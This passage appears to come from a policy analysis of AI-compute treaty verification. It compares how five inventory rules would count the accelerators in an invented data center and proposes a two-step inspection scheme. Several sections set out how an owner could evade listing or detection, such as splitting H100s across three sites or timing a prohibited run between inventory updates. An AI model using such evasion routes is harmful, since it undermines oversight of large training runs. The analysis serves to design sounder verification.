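The 1999 computer rule kept the limit for military buyers in China and similar countries at 2,000 MTOPS and scheduled a rise to 6,500 on January 23, 2000. The US foundry rule also raises its transistor limits on set dates. Dated steps are attractive in a treaty because the parties bargain once, at the start, and a state that wants to stop a step has to persuade the others. But owners would have time to split up their sites before a lower threshold applied, as they would under the draft treaty's staged introduction.

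A bigger drawback is that forecasting is difficult. In December 2001, the president justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors, which come close to that speed, would be widely available in early 2002. The GAO contacted the ten companies the president had named and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. That forecast covered only a matter of months, while a treaty's schedule might have to last ten years.

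A schedule that followed the sixfold estimate exactly would also soon become impractical. Starting from 1,000 H100-equivalents, the threshold would fall to 167 after one year, 28 after two and 5 after three, less than a single H100 server. Smaller reductions, which a technical body could bring forward or delay, seem more realistic.

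## What would each rule count in the same building?

Even with up-to-date thresholds, two reasonable rules can produce very different inventories of the same hardware. The numerical example below places real accelerator products in an invented building with a mixed hall. One company owns all five groups of accelerators and runs each group on a separate network.

| Group | Current work | Network between servers | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Share of building |
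| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 H100s | Training a language model | 400 Gbit/s | 15,840 | 32.4 million | 43% |
| 1,024 H20s | Serving a chatbot | 25 Gbit/s | 2,368 | 2.4 million | 3% |
| 512 H200s | Climate simulations | 400 Gbit/s | 15,840 | 8.1 million | 11% |
| 2,000 L40S cards | Rendering a film | 25 Gbit/s | 5,864 | 11.7 million | 15% |
| 4,000 RTX 4090s | None (switched off) | 1 Gbit/s | 5,285 | 21.1 million | 28% |

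The total is 9,584 accelerators with 75.8 million TPP, or about 4,790 H100-equivalents. The RTX 4090 went on sale a few weeks after Ether mining ended, so these cards are left over from mining a smaller currency such as Kaspa.

The scores depend on reading datasheets correctly. For the RTX 4090, NVIDIA lists 330.3 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 660.6 trillion at 8 bits and 1,321.2 trillion at 4 bits, and all three give a TPP of 5,285. For the L40S, Cisco lists 362.05 trillion at 16 bits, which gives 5,793, and 733 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 5,864. The 8-bit figure counts because it gives the higher score.

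### Five inventories

Suppose the company had to fill in an inventory under each of these rules:

- Chip rule: list data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800.
- Link rule: list clusters with links of more than 100 Gbit/s between servers.
- Network rule: list any set of chips on one network with a total above 12,000,000 TPP.
- Site rule: list any set of chips in one place with a total above 16 H100-equivalents.
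- Use rule: list chips that currently train or run AI models.

Most of these rules are simplified versions of real ones. The link rule uses the speed from the 2023 executive order but drops the order's size threshold. The H100 cluster has about 2 percent of the capacity that the order required, so the company would have had nothing to report under the order. The network rule uses the number from the US rule of November 2026 but counts the chips regardless of the customer.

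| Group | Chip rule | Link rule | Network rule | Site rule | Use rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s, training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H20s, chatbot | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| H200s, climate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| L40S cards, rendering | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090s, switched off | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chips listed | 4,560 | 2,560 | 6,048 | 9,584 | 3,072 |
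| TPP listed | 52.3 million | 40.6 million | 53.6 million | 75.8 million | 34.9 million |
| Share of building's TPP | 69% | 53% | 71% | 100% | 46% |

Only the H100s appear in all five inventories.

### Why the rules disagree

**The H20s** score less than half of what the chip rule requires. They also fall outside both tiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in October 2023, so adding the lower tier to the chip rule wouldn't cover them. The network rule would count them only if there were at least 5,068 on one network. Yet measurements from Yan and colleagues suggest that these 1,024 chips can generate text about as fast as 970 H800s. Only the site rule and the use rule would count them.

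**The H200s** count under the chip, link and site rules because they are fast data-center chips on a fast network. The use rule excludes them because they run climate simulations, and the network rule excludes them because 512 of them total only 8.1 million TPP.

**The L40S cards** pass the chip rule comfortably, though NVIDIA's older L40 would not. The L40 has the same memory and the same number of cores and matrix units, but its datasheet speed at 8 bits is about half as high. It scores 2,896, so a render farm with 2,000 L40s would not appear in the chip rule's inventory.

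The render farm is also just 272,000 TPP below the network rule's threshold. If the studio bought 47 more cards, an increase of about 2 percent, the company would have to list all 2,047.

The link rule excludes the L40S cards only if it doesn't count connections inside a server. Cisco lists the card's connection at 64 GB/s, or 512 Gbit/s, in both directions combined. If such connections counted, the rule would cover the H20s as well as the L40S cards, and its inventory would grow from 2,560 chips to 5,584.

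The use rule leaves out the film work, but rendering programs often use a small neural network to clean up grainy images. If the studio's program does this, its cards run an AI model all day and, read literally, the use rule would count all 2,000 of them.

**The RTX 4090s** fall outside the chip rule because the manufacturer sells them for gaming. The actual US control list covers them because their score is above 4,800. If the chip rule applied to chips installed in data centers instead of chips sold for data centers, its inventory would grow to 8,560 chips and 73.4 million TPP. The link rule omits the cards because their network is slow, and the use rule omits them because they are off.

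The 4,000 cards fall under the network rule because they are still wired together and add up to 21.1 million TPP. That figure is generous because it uses the card's full speed, which halves when the card keeps totals in 32 bits. At half speed, the cards would add up to 10.6 million TPP and fall outside the network rule as well.

### What each rule leaves out

What the missing chips could do matters more than how many there are. At 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, the climate machine would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, and the H20s would need about 76 days. At 16 bits and 30 percent utilization, the render farm would need 53 days. The RTX 4090 mining cards would need 58 days, but they would first need a better network.

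By this measure, the network and use rules do worst, because both omit the climate machine, a cluster that could start a prohibited run within the hour. The network rule lists 71 percent of the building's TPP, more than the chip rule does, but that share includes thousands of idle gaming cards. The mining cards are the fastest hardware the chip rule omits, and the render farm is the fastest the link rule omits.

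The network rule's results also depend heavily on the wiring. If the company connected the climate machine to the render farm, their combined total would be 19.8 million TPP, and 2,512 more chips would go on the list. Connecting all five networks would put every chip in the building on the list.

The American rule behind the 12,000,000 figure could produce another result. Suppose the building is in Malaysia and a Chinese studio rents all the L40S cards. Those cards total just under the threshold, but also renting 18 of the H200s to Chinese companies would push the total over it. All the H20s could presumably go to Chinese customers without adding to the total, because the rule counts chips in category 3A090 and its related entries. These details may change. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and lists the threshold and the method of adding up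 sites among the issues companies should consider raising.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next table shows how many chips the company would list after each of three changes, plus a variant of the second. Each change starts from the original building, and the counts include any new sites.

| Change | Chip rule | Link rule | Network rule | Site rule | Use rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
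| None | 4,560 | 2,560 | 6,048 | 9,584 | 3,072 |
| Climate machine trains an AI model | 4,560 | 2,560 | 6,048 | 9,584 | 3,584 |
| H100s split between two sites | 4,560 | 2,560 | 6,048 | 9,584 | 3,072 |
| H100s split among three sites, counted separately | 4,560 | 2,560 | 4,000 | 9,584 | 3,072 |
| Mining cards get a fast network | 4,560 | 6,560 | 6,048 | 9,584 | 3,072 |

The university hands its H200s to another tenant, who trains a language model on them for 30 days. At 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, the run takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the treaty's limit. At 16 bits and 40 percent, it would take about half the limit. Only the use rule's inventory changes, and only if the company knows about the new job and reports it. If the inventory is due every 90 days, the run could begin after one update and end before the next, and both updates would correctly list the H200s as used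 for climate work.

The chip, link and site rules list the H200s throughout, so a verifier knows where to look, but those inventories don't show that the work has changed. The network rule misses both the machine and the run.

**Two linked sites.** The company moves half of the H100s to another city and continues the same training run over a 25 Gbit/s link, using a low-communication method. Each site has 1,024 H100s and 16.2 million TPP, which is enough to trigger every rule by itself. The five inventories would list the same combined totals, now split between two addresses, but none would show that both sites are training one model unless the company also had to report links between sites.

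A three-way split works better for an evasive owner. Each site then has at most 683 H100s, or about 10.8 million TPP, and the network rule counts none of the 2,048 unless it treats the linked sites as one network. The split doesn't change the site rule's count, because even the smallest site is more than 40 times over that rule's threshold.

**Faster networking for the mining cards.** The company replaces the cards' 1 Gbit/s network with a 200 Gbit/s one. The count under the link rule rises by 4,000 chips, to 61.7 million TPP. The counts under the chip and use rules don't change, because the cards are still gaming cards and still off. The network and site rules already listed the cards, but their entries would show the upgrade only if they recorded network equipment.

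This change would be fairly visible to an inspector. Miners typically connect each card to the motherboard by a single narrow link because mining moves little data, so the company would have to replace the motherboards to make good use of a faster network.

### A two-step rule

None of the five inventories is both complete and informative. The site rule's inventory is the most complete, but it counts a switched-off gaming card the same as an H100 in a training run. A better rule would separate the decision to list a chip from the decision about how closely to inspect it.

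If the accelerators on the site add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents, the company lists, in the first step, every accelerator with at least 1,600 TPP or at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. All five groups qualify, so the inventory has the same 9,584 chips as under the site rule.

A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would give the same result while everything is in one building. But if the company moved each group into its own building elsewhere, only the H100s and RTX 4090s would stay on the list, and the other 3,536 chips would drop off it. With a threshold of 16, the company would need about 300 sites to keep its hardware off the list.

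In the second step, the verifier sets the level of inspection from three facts about each group:

- The use determines what the operator has to show, as with the labels for declared uses.
- The size determines how many pieces of work the verifier re-runs. The aim is a 95 percent chance of catching a prohibited run within a month, with at least one re-run a month for any active group.
- The links determine how closely inspectors watch for a change of use. A group on a fast network can start training within the hour, so it needs continuous metering. For a slower one, regular visits to check the network equipment may be enough.

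A prohibited run would take up 19 percent of the H100s' chip-hours for the month, so the verifier needs 15 re-runs. It would take up 76 percent of the climate machine's chip-hours, so the verifier needs only three.

| Group | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What the operator shows | Re-runs a month | Other checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s | 6 days | Full log of jobs | 15 | Continuous metering |
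| H20s | 76 days | Full log of jobs | 1 | Network visit every quarter |
| H200s | 23 days | Type of job, with samples | 3 | Continuous metering |
| L40S cards | 53 days | Type of job, with samples | 1 | Network visit every quarter |
| RTX 4090s | 58 days | Power disconnected | 0 | Seals, cameras and occasional visits |

The company has to log every job on 3,072 chips, about a third of the total, and the verifier does 20 re-runs a month. Coverage is thinnest on the render farm. A studio that spread a prohibited run over a year would use only 15 percent of its chip-hours, and 12 re-runs, one a month, would have an 85 percent chance of catching it. Two a month would raise that chance to 98 percent.

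The rule handles the three changes reasonably well. If the climate machine's new tenant wants to train a model, the company has to report this in advance, and the machine must then keep a full log. If the company doesn't report it, three re-runs still have a better than 95 percent chance of exposing the month-long run. If the company splits the H100s between two sites, the verifier would do seven re-runs a month at each, which gives almost the same chance of detection as before, even if the verifier hasn't been told that the sites are linked. The company couldn't upgrade the mining cards without breaking the seals.

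All this assumes that the re-runs work, but nobody has fully developed the methods this requires for climate simulations and rendering. If the re-runs don't work, the inventory would still be correct, but the verifier would have to rely on meters and visits for 2,512 of the chips, and a careful operator might get away with a prohibited run on them.

### What the longer list costs

The two-step inventory has about twice as many entries as the chip rule's and three times as many as the use rule's. RTX 4090s make up 42 percent of its entries.

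Compiling the list is a modest job for a company with this much hardware. If a technician needs 30 seconds to find and scan each serial number, two people could finish in about five working days. Keeping the list up to date is ongoing work. If 5 percent of the accelerators break or move each year, the company would file about 480 reports a year, and under the draft treaty it would have to wait for approval before each move.

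Listing machines instead of chips would shorten the inventory to 1,198 entries, since each machine holds eight accelerators. Each entry could give the chip model and the number installed. But accelerators, particularly gaming cards, are easy to remove, and without serial numbers the verifier couldn't tell whether a card in another city had come from this building. The shorter form would make sense only for the sealed mining machines, where a broken seal would reveal a missing card. That would cut the list to 5,584 chips and 500 machines.

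The servers' CPUs could lengthen the list further. The H100, H20, H200 and L40S servers would typically have two CPUs each, or 1,396 in all. If the 1,600 TPP test applied to CPUs and each one scored about 2,000, the company would have to list them all, though they would add less than 4 percent to the total TPP. A single count of the building's CPUs would be enough.
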